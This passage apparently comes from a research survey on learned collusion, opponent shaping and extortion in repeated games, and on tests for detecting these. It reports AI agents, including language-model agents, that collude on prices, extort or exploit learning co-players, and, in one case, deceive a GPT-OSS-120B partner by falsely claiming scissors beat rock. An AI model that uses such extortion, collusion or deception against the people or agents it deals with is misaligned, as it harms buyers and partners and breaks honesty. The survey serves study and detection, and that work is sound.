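
The most informative experiment tested the two parts of CURB separately and together at λ = 0.2. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone left it close to its original level. Using both brought the collusion index close to 0.

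This is consistent with retaliation being one reason prices stay high, but not the only one. Learning that undercutting pays doesn't help a seller whose rival retaliates. If the rival stops retaliating, the seller may still keep its price high because it never learns that undercutting has become profitable. Without a constant-penalty control, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from removing retaliation.

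Forcing one seller to cut its price shows the penalty's effect more directly. In normally trained pairs, the cut led to the usual price war and recovery. Training with the penalty alone at λ = 0.5 removed the visible retaliation. The rival did not respond, and only the forced seller's price fell and recovered.

*Combating Algorithmic Collusion* (Banerjee, 2023) protects sellers from losses due to retaliation instead of discouraging it. If one seller cuts its price and another follows, the platform tops up the first seller's profit to what it earned when it made the cut, as long as that seller keeps its new price. In theory, this should make prices fully competitive without the platform ever paying. In 108 simulations with Q-learners, the platform never had to pay, and the average price fell from 1.69 to 1.59, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. The protection removed about 47% of the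 markup over the competitive price. The remaining markup might reflect incomplete learning, or high prices that never depended on retaliation.

Competitive prices after an intervention also don't prove that retaliation caused the earlier high prices. Sivachandran and Paleja trained sellers under two rules that a platform used to choose which seller to show to buyers. One rule used current prices and the other also considered past prices, but neither measured or penalised retaliation. When the sellers were later tested without the platform, their indices were 0.07 and 0.04.

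The theory behind CURB assumes that colluding learners follow a penal code in equilibrium. The tests on frozen policies make this doubtful, since only one of 1,024 pairs had no profitable deviation. The bound and the theorem don't apply to the other 1,023, though many of these may still have a high signal. Sivachandran and Paleja say they don't know whether the signal remains informative when something other than punishment sustains collusion.

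A signal of 0 doesn't guarantee competitive prices either. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) study a market where the first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best fixed price would have. The second seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution regardless of what the first seller does, so its signal is 0. They prove that if the second seller does even moderately well, both sellers earn a constant fraction of monopoly revenue. For some no-regret algorithms, the second seller can use a price distribution that leaves neither seller with a reason to switch strategies.

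### Cooperation worth keeping

CURB penalises retaliation whether the cooperation it supports is harmful or useful. High prices hurt buyers, but the buyers' losses don't appear in either seller's reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, nobody outside the game loses when the players cooperate, yet tit-for-tat still has a signal of 1. If CURB worked there as it does in the pricing game, the players would first stop reciprocating and then learn that defecting earns more reward. Both would end up with −2 per round instead of −1.

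The penalty alone could also be harmful. An agent that has learned to cooperate unconditionally gets −3 in every round if it later meets a partner that always defects, whereas tit-for-tat would get −3 only in the first round.

Sivachandran and Paleja suggest adjusting the definition of defection so that CURB targets only coordination that harms third parties. This could work for an agent that sets prices and shares a warehouse with its rival. The designer could label price cuts as defections but not overuse of the warehouse, so the agent could still retaliate against overuse. Labelling is harder if the same action, such as refusing to trade with a partner, can serve both purposes, because the label would have to depend on why the agent took it.

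Another option is to penalise the harm directly. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, made sellers run by a language model pay expected damages that rose with their overcharge. This brought prices close to the competitive level even with the prompt that had produced the highest prices, while a warning in the prompt lowered them less. Such a penalty applies to reciprocity only when reciprocity raises prices, but the regulator has to know the competitive price.

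## Opponent shaping: tit-for-tat, extortion and Chicken

The learners in the earlier sections improve their own payoffs without modelling how the other agent learns. An agent that uses opponent shaping models the other agent's learning and chooses its policy partly to influence it. (Researchers say "opponent" even when both players could gain by cooperating.) In the prisoner's dilemma, opponent shaping has produced tit-for-tat, extortion, and a kind of exploitation that leaves the opponent worse off than any fixed extortion policy could. In the game of Chicken, it has produced agents that don't swerve and so crash into each other. Dharna, Lu and colleagues report in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the researchers who built the first two methods were surprised to see tit-for-tat and extortion emerge.

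### How LOLA learns tit-for-tat

The first of these methods was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), from Foerster and colleagues. A naive learner moves its policy parameters θ₁ in the direction that most increases its own return V₁, given the opponent's current parameters θ₂. A LOLA agent tries to increase the return it will get after the opponent's next learning step. It assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which will change its parameters by η∇₂V₂. Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and η is the size of the step. LOLA's update is

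θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ is the agent's own step size. The first gradient term is the naive learner's update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much a change in the opponent's policy would help the agent, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy affects the direction in which the opponent learns.

A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows why this leads to tit-for-tat. With payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, each player starts from −2, and cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability y in every round. The agent cooperates with probability p after the opponent has cooperated and q after it has defected. Over a long game the average payoffs are

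agent: −2 + 2y − [q + (p − q)y]

opponent: −2 + 2[q + (p − q)y] − y.

Let p and q be the agent's probabilities of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and defects, respectively, and let y be the opponent's probability of cooperating. A naive agent lowers both p and q until it always defects, because cooperating only reduces its payoff when y is fixed. But the opponent's gradient is 2(p − q) − 1, so the opponent learns to cooperate if p exceeds q by more than one half. LOLA accounts for this learning by adding 2η(2 − p + q) to the gradient for p and subtracting the same amount from the gradient for q, where η is the opponent's learning rate. If p, q and y all start at 0.5, the full gradient is 4η − 0.5 for p and −4η − 0.5 for q. With η above 1/8, the agent therefore learns to cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection.

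Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind:

| Learners | Share counted as tit-for-tat | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive, gradients estimated from play | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, gradients estimated from play | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The naive learners' 20% probably doesn't indicate cooperation. If a fifth of the pairs had cooperated through tit-for-tat and the rest had always defected, the average payoff would have been about −1.8. The count must therefore include policies that resemble tit-for-tat but don't sustain cooperation.

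LOLA also exploited naive learners, scoring −1.28 to their −1.54. Foerster and colleagues then tried a second-order version, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. It scored −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that LOLA scored against itself, so they found no gain from the second-order version. They left open whether a broader search could find a way to exploit LOLA.

### How a one-round memory can extort

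In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player with one round of memory can force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. They called these policies zero-determinant strategies.

Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the agent's probabilities of cooperating after mutual cooperation, after it alone cooperated, after it alone defected, and after mutual defection. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds with these four outcomes in a long game. The agent cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. Each of its moves after the first also follows one of the four outcomes, so the same share must equal p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Subtracting one from the other gives

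(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

This holds against any opponent, including one with a long memory or one that is still learning. The agent can now choose its four probabilities so that each coefficient equals

φ × [(agent's payoff − P) − χ × (opponent's payoff − P)]

for the outcome in question. P is the payoff of mutual defection, χ is the extortion factor, and φ is a small positive number that keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. The equation then becomes

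agent's average payoff − P = χ × (opponent's average payoff − P).

With an extortion factor of 3 and φ = 1/7, the calculation is:

| Last round | Agent's payoff above −2 | Opponent's payoff above −2 | Agent's minus 3 × opponent's | Coefficient | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2/7 | 5/7 |
| Agent cooperated, opponent defected | −1 | 2 | −7 | −1 | 0 |
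| Agent defected, opponent cooperated | 2 | −1 | 5 | 5/7 | 5/7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under this policy, the agent cooperates five times out of seven after the opponent cooperates, and never after it defects. If the opponent always cooperates, it gets −1.57 and the agent gets −0.71. If it cooperates half the time, it gets −1.79 and the agent gets −1.36. If it always defects, both get −2. In each case the agent's gain over mutual defection is three times the opponent's.

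The opponent still does best by cooperating if its discount factor is above 0.7. Cooperating lowers its reward by 1 now and raises its reward a round later by 2 × 5/7, or about 1.43.

Extortion of this kind can't push any opponent's payoff below −2, the payoff for mutual defection. Both players' gains over mutual defection must have the same sign, and they can't both be negative because the two payoffs never add up to less than −4.

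### M-FOS and the game of learning

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, introduced a method called M-FOS that takes in the opponent's whole course of learning. They treated this as a larger game, in which each step is a complete episode of the prisoner's dilemma:

1. The agent sees both players' policies from the last episode and chooses its entire policy for the next one.
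2. The two policies play the episode, and the agent's return is its reward for that step.
3. The opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule.

The agent learns to maximise its total reward over 100 such steps. It needs no formula for how the opponent learns, because ordinary reinforcement learning can discover what works. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways, with proximal policy optimisation and with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mutates the best networks, and reported the better result for each opponent:

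| Opponent | M-FOS's payoff per round | Opponent's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Naive learner with an optimised starting policy (M-MAML) | −0.67 | −1.86 |
| Best responder | −0.71 | – |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA only when trained with the genetic algorithm. With proximal policy optimisation, M-FOS and LOLA scored almost the same, at −1.03 and −1.02. Against the naive learner, proximal policy optimisation did better than the genetic algorithm, which reached only −0.745. A single training run that finds no exploitation is therefore weak evidence that an opponent cannot be exploited.

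The best responder sees M-FOS's next policy before each episode and adjusts to it with a thousand gradient steps. Lu and colleagues plotted the two players' payoffs and found a nearly straight line that favoured M-FOS. They identify this pattern as extortion but don't give an extortion factor. If the best responder always cooperated, M-FOS's payoff of −0.71 implies that the best responder earned −1.58 and that the factor was about 3, as in the worked example.

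*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) produced extortion in a similar way, by training an agent directly against an approximate best responder. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned to defect first and then play tit-for-tat. With exact long-run payoffs, it learned an extortion policy. When it also trained against a copy of itself, it learned ordinary tit-for-tat. Training against an opponent that always best-responds naturally leads to extortion, because such an opponent will accept any share that beats mutual defection.

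M-FOS needed a similar addition in its self-play experiment, where training began against naive learners and gradually moved to other M-FOS agents. Most of the final policies were close to tit-for-tat.

### Why the learner falls below mutual defection

A fixed extortion policy never leaves an opponent below −2, so it can't have produced the naive learner's −2.14. Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS pushes the learner below −2 by playing tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates often enough, then repeatedly switching between an extortion-like policy and plain defection.

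The simplified model from the LOLA section shows why this works. Suppose the learner changes its cooperation rate by 0.2 times its gradient after each episode. When the agent extorts, it cooperates with probability 0.75 after cooperation and never after defection, so the learner's gradient is +0.5. When the agent defects, the gradient is −1. One episode of defection and two of extortion then bring the learner back to where it started:

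| Episode | Agent's policy | Learner's cooperation rate | Agent's payoff | Learner's payoff | Change in cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defect | 1.0 | 0 | −3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | extort | 0.8 | −1 | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| 3 | extort | 0.9 | −0.875 | −1.55 | +0.1 |
| Average | | | −0.625 | −2.05 | |

The learner cooperates most when the agent defects, because its policy reflects what worked in the previous episodes. By the time the learner starts to defect, the agent is rewarding cooperation again. Constant extortion with the same policy would give the agent −0.75 and the learner −1.5, so switching is better for the agent and much worse for the learner.

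A best responder can't be pushed below the mutual-defection payoff, because it defects against a defecting policy and so guarantees itself −2. This explains why M-FOS goes no further than extortion against it. Other learners can be pushed below that payoff, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) also reports a language-model agent doing this to its opponent.

### What later methods changed

LOLA needs the opponent's parameters, or an estimate of them fitted to the opponent's moves, and M-FOS takes the opponent's policy as input in small games. Later methods were designed to work without this information or to use less computation.

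SHAPER uses one recurrent network that remembers earlier episodes and acts on that history, instead of choosing a separate policy for each episode. LOQA and Advantage Alignment shape the opponent using estimates of how much it values each action. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the opponent picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the return it expects from an action. If the agent retaliates after a defection, the opponent's Q for defecting falls, so the opponent becomes less likely to defect. The agent can calculate this effect without following the opponent's learning steps. Training LOQA took 2 hours in a grid-world game where POLA, an improved version of LOLA, took 8.

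LOQA learned a policy close to tit-for-tat, but the policy could become less likely to retaliate against a defection once the agents were cooperating in every round of the training games. A tester who examines only the final policy might miss retaliation that helped establish cooperation earlier in training.

Some of these results have proved hard to reproduce. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt several methods before comparing them in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. M-FOS again exploited naive learners, scoring about −0.48 to their −2.17, and LOLA's results also held up. LOQA reached its published prisoner's dilemma policy in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none with the released code's settings. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs, though its paper didn't give the payoffs and its authors had released no code for this experiment.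 SHAPER fell slightly short of the target.

Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, trains a network to act as the agent's learning rule. After each match, the network takes the agent's record of play as input and computes how to change the agent's policy. It has no access to the opponent's policy or payoffs.

### Chicken

Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Lu and colleagues used these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first:

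| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Agent goes straight | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

An agent that is sure to go straight leaves its opponent a choice between −1 and −100. LOLA agents learned to exploit this. After one update against most random policies, they went straight with high probability. The table shows each learner's average payoff against each opponent:

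| Opponent | LOLA's payoff | M-FOS's payoff | M-MAML's payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| M-FOS | 0.87 | −0.01 | −1.08 | −1.03 |
| M-MAML | 0.40 | 0.86 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| LOLA | −85.96 | −0.94 | −0.42 | −0.97 |

The two players' payoffs sum to zero in every outcome except a crash, so the crash rate can be calculated from their average payoffs. LOLA and a naive learner together lose 0.03 per round, which means they crash once or twice in 10,000 rounds. Two LOLA agents crash in about 86% of rounds. LOLA's threat leads to almost no losses when the opponent yields and heavy losses when it doesn't. By these figures, LOLA earns more than a naive learner only if fewer than about 1.1% of its opponents also use LOLA.

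The update formula explains both results. Let x and y be the probabilities that the agent and its opponent go straight in a single round. The agent's payoff is x − y − 100xy, and LOLA's gradient for x is

(1 − 100y) + 100η(1 + 100x).

The first part is the naive gradient, which pushes the agent toward swerving if the opponent goes straight more than 1% of the time. The second is the shaping term, which is always positive and grows as the agent goes straight more often. If both players start with a 0.5 probability of going straight, LOLA increases that probability for any η above about 0.01. The same threshold applies if both players always go straight, so neither starts to swerve when η is above it.

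Each LOLA agent expects the other to give way as a naive learner would. *COLA* (2022) calls these agents "arrogant" because they assume they can shape the opponent without having to adapt to being shaped themselves.

But LOLA doesn't go straight against every opponent. M-FOS normally starts from a random policy, and by the time it can choose its own, LOLA is already going straight. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its first policy too, M-FOS earned 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. LOLA probably swerves in this case because the agents compute each probability with an S-shaped function that is almost flat near 0 and 1. One learning step hardly changes an opponent committed to going straight, so the shaping term vanishes and LOLA's ordinary gradient pushes it toward swerving. The flatness may also have prolonged the crashes between LOLA agents. If both become nearly certain to go straight after the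 first update, their own gradients become tiny, and they could be stuck there even with no incentive left to threaten.

Lee and colleagues found the same behaviour in newer methods, using a milder version of Chicken. Each player scored 0 for a crash, 1 for swerving alone, 3 for mutual swerving and 4 for going straight alone. SHAPER and M-FOS, trained only against naive learners, scored about 3.9 per round against a naive learner, which scored 0.98. Against each other they scored 0.26 and 0.06.

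DUOS earned more when it yielded to M-FOS in Chicken, but yielding made M-FOS's threat profitable. DUOS didn't yield when it used a learning rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma, and it earned 0.11 per round, whereas with a rule trained on Chicken itself it yielded and earned 0.98. M-FOS's average over the whole tournament was 1.60 with the first rule and 2.31 with the second. The most that a specially trained opponent could earn against DUOS, above what a tit-for-tat player earned against it, also rose from 0.02 to 0.89.

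An agent that always goes straight in Chicken is the clearest case so far of a learned threat. Yet it would fail the first of the five questions for identifying punishment, and CURB's retaliation signal for it would be 0, because it doesn't react to what the other agent did. The opponent is still punished for failing to swerve, because the two agents then crash. To detect this kind of threat, a tester has to compare the opponent's payoffs from complying and from refusing.

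### The payoff-line test

Press and Dyson's result suggests a test for extortion in games with a small policy table:

1. Freeze the agent's policy.
2. Pair it with many different opponents, such as random one-round-memory policies, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector.
3. Plot the two average payoffs from each pairing as a point, with the agent's payoff on the horizontal axis.
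4. Fit a line and note its slope, how closely the points follow it, and where the two players' payoffs are equal.

A slope of 1/χ through the mutual-defection point indicates extortion with factor χ. Both features are necessary, as these policies show:

| Agent's policy | Slope | Where payoffs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | −1/2 | mutual defection |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | everywhere on the line |
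| Extortion with factor 3 | 1/3 | mutual defection |
| Cooperate after cooperation, and with probability 2/7 after defection | 1/3 | mutual cooperation |

The last policy has the same slope as extortion, but the agent earns less than its opponent unless the opponent always cooperates.

A good linear fit is little evidence of extortion by itself, because with these payoffs any policy that depends only on the opponent's last move, or on no moves at all, gives a perfectly straight line. The line in Lu and colleagues' plot also rises and favours M-FOS, which is stronger evidence than its straightness.

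The choice of opponents can also hide a threat. Almost any random policy eventually sets off grim trigger's permanent defection, so over a long game the points fall on the line for unconditional defection. Only an opponent that never defects reveals that grim trigger would keep cooperating. Pavlov is easier to recognise because its points don't fall on one line.

The test also describes only one policy at a time. M-FOS exploits naive learners by alternating between two policies, and freezing either one would remove the alternation. A tester would have to draw a new line after every episode and compare the lines in sequence.

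### Fixed, learning and identical opponents

Testing agents against different types of opponent can reveal behaviour that one type alone might not. Aghajohari and colleagues tested their best-response-shaping agents and POLA agents in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins of two colours on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

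Against a fixed opponent that takes every coin it can, an agent that never retaliates averages −0.31. The best-response-shaping agents averaged −0.11 and POLA −0.03, which suggests that POLA retaliates more strongly, but counts of individual responses gave the opposite result. When the two kinds of agent played each other, the best-response-shaping agents retaliated in 798 of the 950 cases (84%) where they had cooperated and POLA had defected. POLA retaliated in 22 of 72 such cases (31%). POLA defected more often overall, so it could do well against a constant defector without responding to particular defections.

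Aghajohari and colleagues also tested the agents against a search program that approximates the best response to a fixed policy. The program cooperated fully with the best-response-shaping agents but earned more by defecting against POLA, so POLA's retaliation did not deter it. This is their most direct test of deterrence, although the search could miss a profitable plan. Like the other fixed-policy tests, it also can't show how the agent would change its behaviour as an opponent learned.

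Lee and colleagues ran each prisoner's dilemma match-up twice to test whether an agent shapes a learner. In the first run, DUOS kept updating its policy over 50 matches. The naive learner ended up cooperating in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16%. In the second run, the same learner started from the same point but faced DUOS's final policy, held fixed throughout, and ended up cooperating in 14% of rounds. The final policy alone led the learner to defect in most rounds, so the cooperation in the first run must have come from the sequence of policies before it.

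This comparison separates shaping from the effect of a good fixed policy, but it doesn't identify how DUOS shaped the learner. DUOS could have extorted the learner, switched policies as M-FOS does, or first rewarded cooperation and then exploited the learner before it could react. The result also depends on how fast the opponent learns. A learner that adjusted fully between matches would not have kept cooperating with an agent that mostly defected.

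Pairing an agent with a copy of itself exposes threats that work only because others give in, as LOLA's crashes in Chicken show. It can also expose a fixed extortion policy. If each player's gain over mutual defection must be three times the other's, both gains must be zero, so two such agents each get the mutual-defection payoff of −2. But an agent that adapts can pass this test and still exploit others. Copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93% of rounds, and so did DUOS agents from separate training runs. Yet the same learning rule left a naive learner with less than it would have earned from mutual defection.

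## Extortion of agents that adapt within an episode

An agent can only extort a partner that changes its behaviour in response. The partners in the previous section changed between games, when they updated their policies, and the extorters used methods designed to influence those updates. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found extortion without such methods. Their agents remember the whole game and adjust to an opponent as they play, so another agent can extort them even after training ends.

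### The training pool

Each game is a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. These are the payoffs of the first section with 2 added to each. The learning agents are recurrent neural networks, which carry a summary of the game from round to round.

A learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and the other half against a fixed strategy that remembers only the previous round. The fixed strategy consists of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent has to work out which kind of opponent it faces from the opponent's moves alone.

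Weis and colleagues trained the agents with two methods. Advantage actor-critic, a standard method, trains a network to choose moves and estimate future reward. Predictive policy improvement, their own method, trains a network to predict how games unfold. The agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible move, and favours the move that turns out better. Neither method models how the opponent learns. With both, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other, on average over ten training runs with different random seeds.

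The random opponents probably didn't teach this by rewarding cooperation. As in the simplified model used to explain LOLA, cooperating with a strategy that reacts only to its partner's last move pays only if it raises the chance of cooperation in the next round by more than one half. This is true of one in eight such strategies drawn at random. (The opponents in the pool also react to their own last move, so the exact share will differ.)

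### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

To find out where the cooperation came from, Weis and colleagues ran the suspected stages as separate experiments.

An agent was first trained against only the random strategies and then tested against particular ones. Within a single game, it identified its opponent's strategy and settled on the best response. Its weights didn't change during these games, so the adaptation came entirely from its memory of earlier rounds.

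Next they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, drawing the frozen agent into cooperating on unequal terms. With predictive policy improvement, the new agent earned more than its partner, but its payoff of about 0.9 per round was slightly below the 1 that each would get from constant cooperation. An actor-critic agent trained against a frozen actor-critic agent earned about 1.25. Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complex adversarial strategy, because its games were much less regular.

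In the third experiment, two agents that had learned to extort trained against each other, and both became more cooperative. As the previous section showed, a patient agent does best by cooperating with an extorter, and both agents here faced one. Cooperation rose within each game as the agents adapted. It also rose from game to game as training changed their weights.

This last stage was less reliable with actor-critic. The two extorters at first moved to cooperation, but in some of the five seeds they later fell back to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and don't say how many seeds were affected.

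### Two changes that bring back defection

Weis and colleagues also removed parts of the original set-up. In one variant, each agent received its opponent's identity at the start, encoded as the five probabilities of a random strategy or as a row of zeros for another learner. In the other, the agents never played against random strategies. Both variants ended in mutual defection with either training method.

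Cooperation therefore depends on agents facing varied opponents without knowing who they are. The results fit the extortion account, because an agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to adapt during the game, and an agent that doesn't adapt can't be extorted.

But the first variant also lets an agent keep one policy for random strategies and another for learners. Without the labels, an agent that had learned to cooperate with the few reciprocating strategies in the pool might treat another learner as one of them, and two such agents could start cooperating without any extortion. Games played early in training in the full pool are better evidence for extortion. Both kinds of agent began these games by trying to extort the other learner, and cooperation increased afterwards.

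### The earlier account with separate naive learners

The explanation in three steps comes from Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. They distinguished naive learners from learning-aware agents, which, like M-FOS, are trained on their total reward over a whole series of games. In a prisoner's dilemma simple enough to calculate exact gradients, they found that:

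1. Learning-aware agents extort naive learners, even if they start out always defecting. Over 64 seeds, Press and Dyson's extortion formula fitted the learned policies well, but did not fit random policies.
2. Two agents that have learned to extort become cooperative when they train against each other.
3. Learning-aware agents learn to cooperate in a mixed group that includes naive learners. In a group without naive learners they remain in mutual defection.

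The third result is consistent with the second because agents that start from scratch among themselves never learn to extort. They never see another agent learn, so they have no chance to discover that rewarding cooperation now would bring more of it later. Agents in the mixed group can discover this from naive learners. There, an agent that always defects can do better by sometimes cooperating after a round in which only its partner cooperated, because this encourages a naive partner to keep cooperating.

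The agents of Weis and colleagues adapt quickly during a game, as a naive learner does between games. They also learn, through slow changes to their weights, to exploit that adaptation in others.

Meulemans and colleagues also used a frozen agent to explain a failure of LOLA. When LOLA agents looked 20 learning steps ahead instead of one or a few, pairs of them earned little, as if both always defected. The researchers froze one of these policies and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner cooperated on unfair terms, so the frozen agent was an extorter. The pairs had earned little because each agent was trying to extort the other.

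### Cleaning, harvesting and a freezing beam

Meulemans and colleagues then tried their method in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game on a grid of 20 cells. Apples grow in an orchard on one side, and each is worth 1 to the player who picks it. Dirt collects in a river on the other side. With no dirt, a new apple appears every time step. Each patch of dirt lowers the chance of a new apple by a third, so the three patches present at the start stop growth completely. Either player can clean the river, but cleaning earns nothing, so each would rather harvest while the other cleans.

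As in Gathering, a player can also fire a beam at its opponent, here from up to two cells away. The beam hits 90% of the time and freezes the opponent for five steps. Firing takes the shooter one step and makes the target lose 4.5 steps on average.

A learning-aware agent trained with naive partners got them to do more of the cleaning than it did itself. The naive partners also fired at it less often than at agents trained by rival methods. Even so, the river was cleaner, there were more apples, and the naive partners earned more than they did with those other agents. When the group also contained other learning-aware agents, the learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly among themselves and fired less as training went on. They eventually fired even less than the pairs that included a naive learner.

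The drop in firing could mean that each agent had learned to avoid provoking the other and the beam had become a threat neither needed to carry out. It could equally mean that the agents stopped using the beam to compete for apples because harvesting while the river was clean earned more reward. Meulemans and colleagues report how often agents fired, averaged over five seeds, but not what the other agent had done just before. A tester could tell the two explanations apart by forcing one agent to stop cleaning and checking whether its partner fires.

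### Shaping a language model

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* applies the idea to a small open language model, gemma-2-2b-it. Two copies play a repeated game by answering each prompt with a single letter, and reinforcement learning adjusts a small set of added weights in each. One copy, the naive learner, sees the rules and the last round, and updates after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, also sees how often each outcome has occurred so far. It updates only after five games, so its reward covers several of its opponent's updates.

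Each game had two versions, one with two naive learners and one with a shaper and a naive learner. After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
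| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The shaper's score of 3.96 means it almost always defected while its opponent almost always cooperated. No threat in the shaper's final policy can explain this, because the opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting, a gain of 0.90 or more. The opponent kept cooperating because of what it had learned earlier, when the shaper still cooperated more often.

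Winning at matching pennies is even less like extortion. One player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so cooperation produces no gains to divide. The shaper won because its opponent had become predictable.

The last two games show that shaping can also help the opponent. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting hare is safer, and 90% of the naive pairs ended up hunting hare. Every pair with a shaper hunted stag. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. It led its opponent to cooperate and cooperated in return.

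Chicken needed an extra check because one naive learner, when given a summary of earlier rounds in the current game, got its preferred outcome in 80% of runs, which looked like shaping. But the model's initial behaviour depends on which letters stand for the two actions. When the researchers gave the opponent different letters, the same learner got the worse outcome every time, while a real shaper still earned about 3. A tester who used a single pair of letters could have mistaken the model's initial behaviour for a learned threat.

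### Training a fresh agent against a frozen one

The second experiment of Weis and colleagues can serve as a general test, the fresh-exploiter test:

1. Freeze the agent's weights, but let it keep its memory during play so that it can still adapt.
2. Train a new agent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding the new agent only for its own payoff.
3. Record what both agents earn, and repeat with several seeds.
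4. If the new agent earns more, freeze it too, and check whether its partner would lose by refusing to cooperate.

The test measures how easily other agents can extort the frozen agent, not whether the frozen agent makes threats of its own. To detect those threats, the tester has to train a naive learner against the frozen agent, as Meulemans and colleagues did with LOLA.

Some simple cases show that both payoffs matter. The table gives the best a new agent can do in a long prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs Weis and colleagues used.

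| Frozen agent | New agent's payoff | Frozen agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always replies optimally to the new agent's policy | almost 1.5 | just above 0 |
| Always cooperates | 2 | −1 |

Extortion works best against the optimal replier. The unconditional cooperator loses even more, but the new agent can exploit it without a threat. If a new agent earns more than 1.5, the frozen agent must be earning less than it would from mutual defection, so something other than a threat is making it comply.

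Researchers first used this kind of test in zero-sum games. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an approximate best response to a fixed policy in large games. Their method learned to exploit even an AlphaZero-style agent. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes starting the new agent as a copy of the fixed one, so that it doesn't have to learn the game from scratch.

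Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, ran the test on language models in a bargaining game with ten coins. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the coins are split in proportion to their requests. Both do best in the long run if they report their hands honestly and let the winning hand take everything, which earns each player an average of 50 per round. If both always ask for all ten, they average 27.5 each.

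A new agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model learned to exploit a frozen GPT-OSS-120B in about 50 training steps, averaged over three seeds. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. But the transcripts show deception rather than extortion, which is why the fourth step of the test is necessary. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning, accepted this and asked for fewer coins.

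Piche and colleagues repeated the test on agents trained with Advantage Alignment, one of the shaping methods from the previous section. Over eight seeds, the new agents learned to cooperate, because greedy play scored lower against these opponents. Greedy agents averaged 30.0 against the Advantage Alignment agents, which averaged 41.6 with each other. Against agents trained to maximise the two players' combined reward, greedy agents averaged 50.6 and their partners 17.5. The Advantage Alignment agents weren't entirely fair to these partners either, averaging 44.9 to their 37.1.

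### Repeating the test during training

To find when an agent became vulnerable to extortion, a tester can save copies of it during training and run the fresh-exploiter test on each. The tester can then plot the two payoffs against training time.

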